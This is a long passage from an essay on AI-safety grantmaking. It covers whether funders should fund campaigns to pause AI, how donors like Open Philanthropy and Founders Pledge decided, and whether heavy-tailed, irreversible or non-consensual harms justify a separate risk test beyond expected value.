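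Most grantmakers care about the world as well as about praise, so they have less incentive than a speculator to ignore possible harms. But foundations can still easily do so, because the grantee and the funder both want to publicise a successful grant, while usually nobody wants to claim a harmful one. It can also be very hard to prove that a grant caused harm, as the dispute over OpenAI shows.

One commenter suggested that funders in an impact market could reduce someone's reward for a beneficial project if that person had also taken part in a harmful one. This idea would be easier to use in a foundation, which could count harms against hits when deciding how much money each regrantor or staff member may give away next year.

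But if one harmful grant could end a career and a hit earned only praise, staff would turn down projects that were well worth the risk. A foundation can avoid this by having staff estimate in writing, before they approve a grant, how likely it is to do harm and how much. It can then judge them partly on that estimate, as Drescher's rule was meant to judge projects. Someone who accepted a well-researched 2% risk and was unlucky deserves much less blame than someone who never asked about the risk, even if the second person's grant turned out well.

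## Funding campaigns to slow AI development

Grantmakers who wrote down how much harm they expected from a grant would have disagreed most about campaigns to pause or slow AI. Supporters thought a successful campaign might prevent a catastrophe. Others who were just as worried about AI thought it might discredit the whole effort to regulate AI.

Campaigns to slow AI development began in earnest in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May, Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI to seek a global pause on the most capable models. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a separate organisation with a similar aim.

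### Hopes and fears in 2023

That year Kat Woods of Nonlinear, a small AI safety non-profit, announced a network that would show each application to more than fifty funders. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy warned that a harmful project will eventually find a funder if it applies to enough of them. In her experience, a substantial fraction of rejected longtermist applications, though far from all, looked as if they would do more harm than good on average, and weren't just poor value. She gave no examples, so it isn't clear how many were campaigns to slow AI development.

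Woods replied that AI safety is too uncertain for anyone to be so confident. She thought that if you asked 100 informed effective altruists about a project, a majority would rarely call it harmful. That may be true, but a majority is the wrong test when the minority expects much more harm than the majority expects good. If 70 people expect a campaign to do 10 units of good and 30 expect it to do 50 units of harm, the average estimate is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8 units.

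A commenter connected with MATS, the training programme, feared that campaigns to slow AI might make demands that were vague, unachievable or impossible to verify, and might cause controversy that damaged "later, better efforts". Inspectors could measure compliance with a ban on training runs above a fixed amount of computing power, but a ban on "dangerous AI" would let each company claim that its own model was safe. Controversy could also make slowing AI the cause of one political party, and Bergal was wary of policy projects partly because of this risk.

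Some people approved of one part of a campaign but had doubts about another. One commenter liked a protest at which demonstrators gave Meta's employees copies of a GovAI paper, because it might start useful discussions inside the company. But the commenter was unsure about calling for a pause, because the term could mean several quite different policies and the call might backfire even though the public seemed to agree with it.

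Supporters mainly hoped that campaigns would make politicians willing to act. Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. He wanted people who believed that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would kill everyone to say so "loudly and repeatedly". But he credited most of the concrete progress to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes, on things like export controls and companies' safety policies. If he is right, a campaign can create demand for new rules but will achieve little unless someone else has workable rules ready.

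In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the research group AI Impacts criticized people in AI safety for treating the enormous difficulty of alignment research as a reason to try harder, but the difficulty of slowing AI as a reason not to try. This is a good reply to anyone whose only objection to campaigns is that they are unlikely to work, because hits-based funders regularly support research that will probably fail. It doesn't address the concern of the commenter from MATS, who feared that a campaign would do harm.

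### When there is little left to spoil

Another commenter wanted funders to lower their bar and worry less about harm, since there might be only months left to get a moratorium. The commenter from MATS had anticipated a more general version of this argument, in which funders should support a wide range of projects because, if the default outcome is very bad, there must be more ways to improve the world than to harm it.

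The argument is partly right. Suppose a campaign has a 10% chance of succeeding, which would halve the chance of a catastrophe, and a 20% chance of backfiring, which would halve the chance of a good outcome. The table shows how the campaign's value depends on what would happen without it.

| Chance of catastrophe without the campaign | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net change in the chance of a good outcome |
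|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5 points | 1 point | +3.5 points |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 5 points | −2.5 points |
| 10% | 0.5 points | 9 points | −8.5 points |

The campaign is worth running only if the chance of catastrophe without it is above two-thirds. Two people who agree about its odds of success and of backfiring can therefore disagree about whether to fund it because one is more pessimistic about AI. When catastrophe is already likely, a project can do less additional harm and more good, but it is no more likely to succeed.

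The commenter from MATS replied that projects on safety standards and on governing computing power were on track to be quite good, so there was a lot to lose. He was arguing about which row of the table applies. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 90% if nobody did anything, but at 50% given the work already under way. The 50% row is then the right one for judging a new campaign, and in that row the campaign does harm on average.

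His critic asked how much later the better efforts would come. A campaign can't spoil efforts that would have come too late anyway. If backfiring could hurt only later efforts, and those had a 40% chance of arriving in time, the expected loss in the 50% row would fall from 5 points to 2, and the campaign would be marginally worth running. More than three years later, governments are still developing ways to test and regulate AI, so there were later efforts to protect.

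### Who paid

The Future of Life Institute has been the clearest supporter of pause campaigns. In 2025 PauseAI, which had more than 600 members and chapters in 13 countries, announced funding from the institute and advertised four paid jobs. The institute's *PauseAI US*, published in May 2026, lists a $200,000 grant to the American group for raising public awareness and building community support.

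PauseAI US struggled to raise money in 2024. It received several of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's quick speculation grants but, to Elmore's surprise, nothing in the main round. By November, the group was fully funded only until the end of the year. The fund's evaluators may have thought the campaign harmful, unlikely to work, or less valuable than other applicants. Grantable's *Pauseai Us*, a profile based on tax filings, lists $100,000 from Manifold for Charity for work through mid-2025. Elmore was collecting donations through Manifund at the time, so much of that sum may have come from other donors.

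The latest grant listed on Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* page was $176,000 in 2020, three years before PauseAI was founded. Elmore wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause. She believes it was protecting Anthropic's interests.

That is her account alone. Open Philanthropy had ties to Anthropic through Karnofsky's marriage and Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board, but these don't establish a motive. Muehlhauser says that groups Open Philanthropy supports regularly propose rules that nearly all the leading AI companies seem to oppose. He also says that most outsiders' guesses about why it refused a project are wrong, but outsiders will keep guessing as long as Open Philanthropy doesn't publish its reasons.

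Elmore's better argument is that effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then cited the small turnout as a reason to dismiss the idea of a pause. Funders can make the same mistake by refusing to fund a campaign and later treating its small size as evidence that campaigning doesn't work.

### Four researchers for every advocate

The most detailed criticism of funders came from Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws. CAIP was not a pause campaign, but it depended on the same small group of donors as the pause campaigns did. In May 2025, Green-Lowe warned that CAIP would have to shut down unless it found money within 30 days.

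He set out his case in a series of posts, which he outlined in *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed. A good proposal can't become law until somebody drafts it as a bill and persuades legislators to vote for it. He listed eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail. Muehlhauser had noticed much the same problem with his own list of twelve in 2023, which gives this part of the criticism some independent support.

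Green-Lowe suspected that funders preferred research because most of their grantmakers had been researchers. He read the public profiles of grantmakers at five funders of AI safety: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy. He found one clear expert in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little political experience. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each of the ten as 15% of one, for a total equivalent to five advocacy experts. He counted 19 researchers by a similar method, almost four for every advocacy expert.

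The ratio of researchers to advocates depends heavily on the five borderline cases, which included jobs that Longview had not yet filled. It would be about two to one if all five were advocates and nearly nine to one if all five were researchers. Green-Lowe also left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous evaluators and the outside experts whom funders consult, though he thought many of those experts were too junior to be much help.

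A funder with good reasons to prefer research would also hire people who understood it, so even an exact ratio would not prove bias. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told Green-Lowe that political advocacy as a whole seemed unpromising. Lack of contact with advocacy can't explain his opinion, because he had worked at CAIP until early 2024.

Green-Lowe sent drafts to all five funders a week before he published. Some staff corrected errors, but he says nobody answered his main criticism. He credited Open Philanthropy with hiring a governance expert in April 2025, and Longview was advertising for an AI policy specialist by June. He thought both had acted too late.

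He also published what funders told him when they refused to fund CAIP, which is better evidence of what they feared than the staff count.

| Funder | Reason given to CAIP |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Impact below an "especially high bar" for lobbying groups; doubts about CAIP's political skill |
| Longview Philanthropy | Better opportunities in AI policy than its donors could afford |
| Long-Term Future Fund | No reason in the formal refusal; a manager later worried that CAIP blurred extinction with lesser AI risks and might soften its message to gain influence |
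| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Stronger policy groups competed for the money; one evaluator mainly followed the advice of people in Washington |
| Macroscopic Ventures | None |

None of these funders told Green-Lowe that CAIP would leave the world worse off. The Long-Term Future Fund manager came closest, because an advocate who confuses officials about the danger could make it harder for others to explain it. Most of the funders' reasons concern how much good CAIP would do compared with other applicants. However, a commenter warned small donors about harm. Eight funders had passed on CAIP, and the commenter thought donors could not assume that political advocacy was safe.

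Green-Lowe wanted funders to score applicants on written criteria, such as the number of meetings, papers or laws they produced per dollar. This would help applicants understand a refusal, and might stop grantmakers from favouring their friends. But these criteria all measure how much a group achieves, so a group that got a harmful law passed would score well. Open Philanthropy's published criteria include whether applicants understand the risks of their project, but its refusal letter didn't discuss CAIP's understanding of those risks.

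CAIP stopped operating in June 2025. Green-Lowe had a stake in the dispute, but he was right that a funder can't learn much from its refusals if nobody records the reasons.

### Protecting the world or protecting the funder

Open Philanthropy also told CAIP that money for lobbying groups was scarce because of "heightened sensitivities". That phrase could refer to a danger to the public, or to legal trouble or embarrassment for a donor. Funders can easily confuse the public risk with their own, because a clumsy protest may both annoy legislators and embarrass its funders.

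One way to tell whether a funder is worried about its reputation or about harm is to ask how it would feel if another donor made the grant. It should be glad if it fears only for its own name. If it thinks the project would do harm, it should warn the other donor, because the damage would be the same whoever paid.

By this test, at least some of the refusals by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, were not about harm to the world. The foundation told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. In late 2024 Muehlhauser wrote that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors. He considered it especially urgent because most people in AI policy were personally left of centre. He said that other donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, but that there were too few good projects to fund.

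One person who replied to him doubted this, arguing that the largest donor's reluctance discouraged people from starting such groups at all. If so, a donor's caution about its reputation could worsen the polarisation that funders feared campaigns would cause. Advocates on the left would find money more easily than advocates on the right, and AI safety would increasingly look like a left-wing cause. But Good Ventures funds many groups that work with Republicans, which makes this less likely.

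The same critic expected Open Philanthropy's estimates of a project's value to be less accurate where Good Ventures had strong opinions about reputation, because the staff needed to stay on good terms with their main donor. A funder can guard against this by recording a project's estimated harm to the public separately from its risk to the donor, which makes staff less likely to describe an embarrassing project as dangerous.

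People also sometimes see concern for reputation where there was none. A supporter of AI Safety Camp thought it would be "political suicide" for Open Philanthropy to fund the camp, given some of its leader's public positions. The head of the Open Philanthropy team that had assessed the camp replied that the leadership's part in protests by the group Stop AI had not affected the decision, and that she thought protests alone were quite unlikely to matter much for any training programme. She did not say how Open Philanthropy would have judged an application to fund the protests themselves.

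Reputation can matter to the applicant too. Muehlhauser noted that some groups prefer donors with no connection to Open Philanthropy or to AI companies. A pause campaign would have good reason to avoid money from Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic, because critics of AI companies might stop trusting a campaign he funded.

### Grants and forecasts in 2026

Some funders now pay for political work on AI without funding campaigns for a pause. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*, by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, describes five grants that total about $1.16 million. Nearly two-thirds of the money went to improving tests of AI systems, mostly tests of whether they manipulate people. Of that, FAR.AI, a research non-profit, received $500,000 and Apart Research received $200,000. Both grants were for work that would help the European Union's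 AI Office enforce its rules. Another $63,000 went to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard for comparing test results.

The other two grants were closer to campaigning. Founders Pledge gave the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, $100,000 for polling and press work to defend Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new models. The campaign is political, but its demand is specific and achievable because the institute already exists. Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit, got $301,600 to coordinate about 130 organisations. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that can break into computer networks on its own, dozens of groups had responded separately and sometimes contradicted each other. Uncoordinated responses can discredit advocates, and Founders Pledge is trying to reduce this problem by helping them work together, which a funder can't do by refusing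 them grants.

Despite fears of polarisation, AI policy has not split neatly along party lines. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. PauseAI says its volunteers were among those who contacted senators. In June 2026 President Trump, a Republican, signed an order for the government to evaluate the most capable models' hacking abilities before release. Both parties will evidently support some restraints on AI. However, a senator can defend a state's right to regulate without wanting to slow AI development, and testing a model before release is a much smaller step than a pause.

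The fear that pause campaigns would discredit calls to slow AI also looks weaker than it did in 2023. In 2026 employees of AI companies, and then the heads of some of those companies, publicly called for pacing AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic did so in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman agreed with him. Three years of pause campaigns had not kept industry leaders from saying that AI was moving too fast.

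The company heads may have made these calls because of what they saw their own models do, rather than because the campaigns persuaded them. The campaigns could still have done damage, since company heads might have spoken sooner if they hadn't associated the idea with protesters. Amodei asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and international cooperation, which is much less than the global halt that PauseAI wants. A funder could learn more by asking congressional staff what they think of AI risk before and after campaigners visit them.

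The worry about vague demands has held up best. The Future of Life Institute summarises PauseAI US's message as "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." This leaves open which systems count as powerful, who judges whether they are safe, and how to check that other countries have stopped too. "Pacing" leaves most of the same questions open. Now that company heads have endorsed some kind of slowdown, a new campaign can probably do less to legitimise or discredit the idea than one could in 2023. Its value will depend more on whether it asks for something a government could enforce.

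## Whether possible catastrophe calls for a separate test

Claire Zabel and Kat Woods disagreed about how many longtermist projects would do harm, but neither said how bad the worst ones might be. The size of the harm matters as much as its frequency. If one project in a hundred does harm, a funder can almost ignore the danger when the harm is no larger than a typical success, but not when it is a thousand times larger.

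Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive Altruism*, argue that the worst projects may do orders of magnitude more harm than moderately harmful ones. They reach this conclusion by applying to harm the same arguments that effective altruists make for seeking hits.

### The lower tail

They start from what they call the heavy-tail hypothesis, which holds that the best causes and charities do orders of magnitude more good than average ones and account for a substantial part of all the good that altruists do. If this is true, research to find the best options is very valuable, a funder can accept many failures, and the average result of past giving is a poor guide to what a new project might achieve. Hits-based giving loses most of its justification if the hypothesis is false.

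Effective altruists had supported the hypothesis partly with examples of extreme success and studies of health programmes. *Collection of existing material on 'impact being heavy-tailed'* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord calculated from one such study that if every programme received equal funding, the top 20% would produce 80% of the benefits. Their remaining argument was that charity has no efficient market. Investors who find an underpriced share buy it until the price rises, but nobody gets rich by finding an unusually good charity, so the opportunity to fund it can last for years.

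Kokotajlo and Oprea think all of this applies to harm as well. For example, the Black Hand, a small Serbian secret society, helped to bring about the assassination that led to the First World War, which might otherwise have taken a different form or not have happened. The market argument carries over too. A restaurant that poisons its customers loses them, but the people a charity hurts are seldom the people who pay for it, so a harmful charity can also last for years. The health studies are less help, because they cover programmes that experts thought worth considering, which leaves out the harmful ones, so they can't show how harmful programmes get.

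The paper adds three arguments of its own. One concerns crowding out, which Bergal also feared in policy work. Suppose a capable group would have had a 20% chance of winning a treaty worth 1,000 units. A weaker group starts first, the capable group stays away, and the chance falls to 12%. The weaker group has done 80 units of expected harm, but observers will see only a success or a project that achieved nothing. The harm from crowding out can be as large as the benefit that success would have brought.

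Another argument is that a project's effects come from several factors multiplied together, which produces extreme results. The good that bed nets do, for example, depends on how many people receive them, what share of them sleep under the nets and how common malaria is. If four such factors are each equally likely to be 1 or 10, one project in sixteen reaches the maximum of 10,000, and those projects do about two-thirds of the total good.

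Multiplying positive numbers never gives a negative one, so this argument supports a lower tail only if some factor can reverse the whole effect. This is often possible in AI policy, where a law's effect depends on how many companies it covers, how much they change, how long the law lasts and whether the change is an improvement. If the change is harmful, the wide coverage, large changes and long duration that would have made the law a hit make it a disaster instead.

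Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that someone who knows nothing about a set of projects should allow for effects ranging over many orders of magnitude, and they put the burden of proof on people who deny that this range includes very large harms. That is a good reason to investigate, but not knowing what the projects' effects will be isn't evidence that large harms are common.

William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, had suggested that the value of a class of projects is roughly the value of its best member. Kokotajlo and Oprea reply that a class can do net harm even if almost every project in it does good. If 99 charities each do 10 units of good and the hundredth does 2,000 units of harm, the class does 1,010 units of net harm. A donor who studied any of the 99 would have no reason to suspect this.

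Preventing such a disaster would itself be a hit, so a donor may do more good by stopping a harmful project than by starting a good one. *Counterproductive Altruism* also connects the lower tail to the "institutional critique", the complaint that effective altruists neglect political and economic institutions. Whole classes of giving, such as food aid or philanthropy by billionaires, might do more harm than good.

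### How heavy are the tails?

The best data on the upper tail come from global health. *Charity cost effectiveness really does follow a power law* finds that 93 cost-effectiveness estimates fit a power law with an exponent of 1.11. Under that law, about one in thirteen of the programmes above any given level of cost-effectiveness exceeds ten times that level. If every programme received equal funding, the top 1% would do about 63% of the good.

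The same numbers might also fit a log-normal distribution, which tends to result from multiplying many independent factors. The two distributions look alike in the middle but differ at the extremes, and *Unravelling the Mystery of Distributions of Impact* points out that the extremes are what matter to people searching for the very best projects. Data seldom settle which distribution is right, and figures on wars, citations and terrorism are consistent with either.

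Estimates also exaggerate the differences between programmes, because chance errors in studies can make one mediocre programme look excellent and another useless. Simulations in the same test suggest that the true distribution therefore has a thinner tail than the measured one.

Brian Tomasik, an essayist on effective altruism, doubts that charities usually differ astronomically in *expected* cost-effectiveness. Lottery tickets pay very different prizes, but all are worth the same before the draw. AI safety grants could also have very different results even if funders cannot tell in advance which will do better. Likewise, if nobody can recognise a harmful grant beforehand, a heavy lower tail is a reason to worry about the whole programme but not to screen individual grants.

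Most failed projects probably never change anything important, so their effects cluster around zero. Some people therefore accept the upper tail and reject the lower one, but the lower tail consists of the few projects that do change something important, for the worse. A better objection is that altruists are trying to do good, which should make large harms rarer than large benefits. How much rarer depends on how well people can tell which goals are good, and Muehlhauser found very little agreement about that in AI governance.

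The evidence for a heavy lower tail therefore consists of examples and general arguments rather than measurements. Nobody has shown by measurement that the tail is light either, so the lack of data should give a funder little reassurance.

### Harm that the calculation already counts

A heavy lower tail does not by itself show that funders need a separate test, because expected value already subtracts harm. Muehlhauser needed no special rule to halve the value of a risky grant in his calculation. A special rule can even make decisions worse. Suppose a fund requires a net expected benefit of at least 40 units. A project with 60 units of expected benefit and 20 of expected harm just qualifies. If the fund then raises the minimum to 50 because the project is risky, it counts the same harm twice and rejects a good grant.

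Almost any project could do harm. Planting trees, for example, can warm the climate where dark forest replaces reflective snow. A funder who refused every grant with an imaginable danger would make none, and refusing is also risky when the default outcome is bad. One sensible guideline is to reject a project with a clear and specific benefit only if its danger is comparably clear and specific. Some donors have weighed AI projects this way and concluded that harm is nearly as likely as good, so they find little in the field they want to fund.

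The argument against a separate test works for a funder who knows the odds and whose only aim is to maximise expected value. Real funders don't know the odds, and many people reject that aim when lives are at stake.

### Harms missing from the record

If nine in ten grants disappoint, a funder will learn this from a few years of results. Results are a poorer guide to rare disasters. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes an imaginary fire insurer whose largest possible fires are so costly that its expected profit is minus infinity. The insurer fixes the causes of fires as they come up and eliminates 95% of them. Its expected profit is still minus infinity because the largest fires remain possible, and it now has fewer moderate fires to serve as warnings. Bankruptcy law or a government rescue would limit a real insurer's losses, as the essay acknowledges, but neither would limit the harm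 from a pandemic caused by a fund.

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants. If each grant had an independent 1 in 275 chance of causing a disaster, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them did. If a disaster did 10,000 units of harm, each grant would carry about 36 units of expected harm. A clean record over hundreds of grants is therefore compatible with a risk large enough to cancel much of the good they do.

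A reviewer who works from past results will leave the harm out of the expected value, which is a reason to correct the estimate to include it.

### Errors that pick the projects

Even if a fund's estimates are right on average, the projects it chooses will tend to be worse than they looked, because it chooses the ones that looked best, and some of them looked best by mistake. *Expected value estimates you can take somewhat literally* explains that even when estimates closely match projects' actual value, the project with the highest estimate is unlikely to be the best one. The less closely they match, the further the chosen projects tend to fall short of their estimates. The unilateralist's curse has a similar cause, but this error can occur even when there is only one funder.

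Errors in estimating value do the most damage with risky projects, because possible harms are hard to estimate. Imagine a fund with 100 speculative applicants and 100 risky ones, all truly worth 20 units. Staff misjudge each speculative project by 10 units, up or down, and each risky one by 100. The fund requires an estimated value of at least 40 units. It rejects every speculative project, since none looks better than 30, and accepts the roughly half of risky projects that look worth 120. The fund therefore supports only risky projects, even though they are no better than the speculative ones and are truly worth less than the 40 units it requires.

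The remedy is to pull every estimate towards the average for similar projects, and to pull less reliable estimates further. In this example, a full correction would bring all 200 estimates back to 20. A higher bar for risky projects, like the one Bergal defended for policy work, is a crude way of doing the same thing. It counts harm twice only if staff have already made the correction, so a fund should decide which of the two to use.

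### Harms that nobody can undo

A grant that achieves nothing leaves the funder free to try something else, but some harms take that chance away. Suppose a policy is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm a year for ten years, and everyone will know which it is after the first year. If the government can repeal a harmful policy at that point, the expected value is 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 450 units. If repeal is impossible, the expected value is 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 0.

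An expected-value calculation handles this correctly when it includes the funder's option to stop. Comparing the two policies by their first-year effects is a mistake because those effects are identical.

Making many grants is also less reassuring than usual when some could do irreversible harm. The table assumes that each grant independently has a 10% chance of success and a 1% chance of doing irreversible harm.

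| Number of grants | Chance that every grant misses | Chance that at least one does irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 200 | less than one in a billion | 87% |

The middle column uses the same arithmetic as for the long shots, and the right-hand column is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for *n* grants. A larger portfolio protects the funder only against null failure, and each added grant raises the chance that something will go irreversibly wrong.

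Defenders of expected value answer that with many independent projects, the successes will outweigh the harms. If 1,000 projects each have a 20% chance of doing harm, about 800 will do none. This is a good answer when harms are about as large as successes and their effects add up. Fifty grants from the table would on average produce five hits and half a harm. If each hit adds 100 units of value and each harm subtracts 100, the average net gain is 450.

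Judging each grant alone fails when one harm can destroy what the other grants achieved. Suppose each grant has a 10% chance of a hit worth 100 units and an independent 1% chance of a catastrophe that wipes out the value of every grant. Fifty grants would produce an average of 500 units without a catastrophe, but the chance of avoiding one is about 60.5%, so their expected value is about 303. Expected value peaks at about 366 with 100 grants and falls to about 268 with 200. Beyond 100 grants, each additional grant lowers the expected value of the whole programme, even without counting harm to the rest of the world. A reviewer who judges each grant alone, and counts only the loss of that grant's own benefits, would approve all 200.

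Here too, the reviewer's error is in what they count. A funder who calculated the expected value of the whole programme would know when to stop. If the grants all promote the same mistaken goal, they are not independent, and spreading the money among fifty groups gives no protection.

### People who never agreed to the risk

A patient who chooses a dangerous operation accepts the risk for the sake of the benefit, but people who would die if a thief stole a file of answers about biological weapons have not agreed to that risk. Expected value calculations leave out this difference because they give a death that a project causes the same weight as one it fails to prevent.

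Most people think it is wrong to kill one person to save five, even though four more people would survive. On that view, the double-edged grant, which has a 20% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 10% chance of causing 5,000, may be wrong even if those probabilities are accurate.

The strength of this objection depends on who bears the risk. If the grant affects 100,000 people who are all equally exposed, it gives each of them a 1% chance of being saved (0.2 × 5,000 ÷ 100,000) and a 0.5% chance of being killed. Each person would be safer with the grant and would have reason to agree to it if asked. But if the grant might save people in one country and kill people in another, those in the second country bear the risk with no chance of benefit.

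An AI catastrophe would affect everyone, so supporters of a risky AI project can say that the people it endangers are also the people it might save. But those people disagree about the size of the danger. Nobody asks them whether they accept it, and future generations can't be asked.

A better estimate could address the reasons about records, selection and irreversibility, but not this one, which implies that expected value shouldn't be the only standard. A funder who accepts it needs a limit on risk to others, since forbidding all such risk would forbid driving. The funder could, for example, refuse any project that imposes more than a set chance of death on people who don't stand to gain, however large the benefits. This would be a separate test, because a project could pass an accurate expected-value calculation and still fail it.

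### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Another way to reject expected value is to care more about bad outcomes than their probabilities warrant. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory of this kind, which Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* uses to model bad states of the world. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. If the weight equals the chance, the result is ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person uses a smaller weight, such as the square of the chance.

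The long shot has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, so with squared weights it is worth 0.1² × 5,000 = 50. The calculation for the double-edged grant starts at −5,000, the value of the disaster. The grant has a 90% chance of avoiding the disaster and a 20% chance of a hit, so it is worth −5,000 + 0.9² × 5,000 + 0.2² × 5,000 = −750.

| Grant of $1 million | Expected value in deaths prevented | Value with squared weights |
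|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | 500 | 500 |
| Long shot | 500 | 50 |
| Double-edged grant | 500 | −750 |

A risk-averse funder would reject the double-edged grant. But risk aversion also cuts the value of the long shot by nine-tenths, so a funder who applied it to each grant would have to give up most hits-based giving.

That changes if the funder applies the theory to the state of the world. Suppose a good future is worth 1,000 units, a catastrophe is worth 0, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. A grant that cuts that chance to 9% gains 10 units of expected value, the same as a sure improvement of 10 units. With squared weights, the grant raises the value of the future from 0.9² × 1,000 = 810 to 0.91² × 1,000 = 828, a gain of 18 units, while the sure improvement is still worth 10. Someone who is risk-averse about the world therefore has more reason to fund long shots against catastrophe.

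A project that is equally likely to raise or lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point leaves the overall chance at 10%, so its value is zero with either set of weights. When catastrophe is the only thing at stake, Buchak's theory and expected value both rank projects by how much they lower its overall probability, so Buchak's theory adds no separate penalty for projects that might backfire.

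Richard Pettigrew argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that even people who accept longtermists' values should choose with a theory that can give worse outcomes more weight. A very long future full of suffering could be worse than human extinction, so a sufficiently risk-averse longtermist might care more about avoiding such a future than about preventing extinction.

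In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak argues that risk avoidance and ambiguity aversion, a dislike of acting on unknown probabilities, can each be a good reason to divide money between charities. Ambiguity aversion fits AI grants well. If the expected value of a policy grant could lie anywhere between −10 and +30 units, an ambiguity-averse funder might put 80% of the weight on the low end. The grant is then worth 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 30 = −2 units, and the funder refuses it. The result depends heavily on the 80% weight, which reflects the funder's attitude to ambiguity rather than evidence about the grant.

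Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, objects that risk aversion belongs in choices about our own lives, and that we should maximise expected welfare in choices that affect other people. The argument from consent also starts from the fact that the funder is gambling with other people's lives, but it reaches the opposite conclusion. Snowden's view is more persuasive when everyone shares the risks and benefits, because a cautious funder would then leave each person worse off in expectation, and less so when one group bears the danger for another's benefit.

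### Wanting to make a difference

Many donors want *their* money to do good and would hate to find that it did harm, and a grantmaker may be thinking about this rather than the state of the world. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this desire from true benevolence, which is a desire that the world be better. Donors with either desire would often make the same choice, but their choices can differ when they are also risk-averse.

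Suppose a law would help if AI advances quickly and hurt if it advances slowly, and both are equally likely. Without the law, the future is worth 0 units if AI advances quickly and 100 if it advances slowly. With the law, it is worth 110 if AI advances quickly and 0 if it advances slowly. Either way, there is an even chance of getting 0, but the other outcome is worth 110 with the law and only 100 without it. Anyone who cares only about how good the future is should want the law. A donor who is anxious about doing harm sees an even chance of adding 110 units or destroying 100, and may well refuse to support it.

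The donor has violated stochastic dominance, the principle that people should prefer an option if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Greaves and colleagues show that a natural combination of risk aversion and the desire to make a difference leads to such violations.

They also show that it leads to collective defeat, in which every donor follows this preference and the world ends up worse by the standards of benevolence. Suppose exactly one of ten dangers will strike, and each of ten donors has a different danger they could prepare for. Preparing does 100 units of good if that danger strikes and none otherwise. Each donor could instead do 5 units of good for certain, and a donor who fears achieving nothing will choose this. If all ten do so, they achieve 50 units in total, when preparing for the dangers would have achieved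 100, whichever one struck.

*Better difference-making views* replies that a donor can keep the desire and avoid these problems. One way is to rank each option's possible results from worst to best before comparing them. In the law example, the donor compares 0 with 0 and 100 with 110, and accepts. But this ignores whether the law caused the bad result, which is what troubled the donor. Another way is to stop treating inaction as the natural baseline. That would help funders who feel responsible for the harm their grants do but not for the harm their refusals allow.

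Risk aversion is thus a weaker basis for a separate test than it first appears. Donors who are risk-averse about the state of the world will treat backfiring projects much as they would if they maximized expected value. They would single those projects out if they were instead risk-averse about their own record, but this would also lead them to make choices that leave the world worse.

### When a screen pays

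A funder that judges projects by expected value may still want a harm screen as a practical tool, because reviewers who are asked only about success will miss some harms. The screen will also stop some good projects by mistake.

In a hypothetical portfolio of 100 grants, one does harm of size *L*, and each of the other 99 has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good, for an expected total of 990 units. A screen stops the harmful grant half the time and stops a fifth of the others. On average, it prevents 0.5 × *L* of harm and loses 0.2 × 990 = 198 units of good, so it does more good than harm if *L* is more than 396 units, about the good done by four hits.

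That threshold rises from 396 units to 3,996 if only one grant in 1,000 is harmful, or to 596 if reviewing each grant takes resources worth one unit. If the screen is no better than chance, so that it stops a fifth of all grants, harmful or not, it is worthwhile only when *L* is above 990. The 100 grants then do net harm together, and the funder would do better to make none of them. In practice, Tomasik's point about expected differences means that a screen is useful only if reviewers can recognise dangerous projects better than chance.

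The figure of 396 also assumes that the funder leaves the refused money unspent, but it can use that money for other grants. On average, the screen frees the money from 20.3 grants, of which 19.8 are harmless and 0.5 harmful. If each replacement grant is worth *v* units, the threshold falls to 396 − 40.6 × *v*.

| Expected value of each replacement grant | The screen pays if the harm exceeds |
|---|---|
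| 0 units (money unspent) | 396 units |
| 2 units | 315 units |
| 5 units | 193 units |
| 8 units | 71 units |

If the replacements are harmless and worth 10 units each, the same as the grants the funder refused, the screen is worthwhile even when the "harmful" grant would have done nothing. The only loss from a false alarm is then the time spent on review. If the replacements come from the same pool of applicants, some will be harmful too, so they need the same screen.

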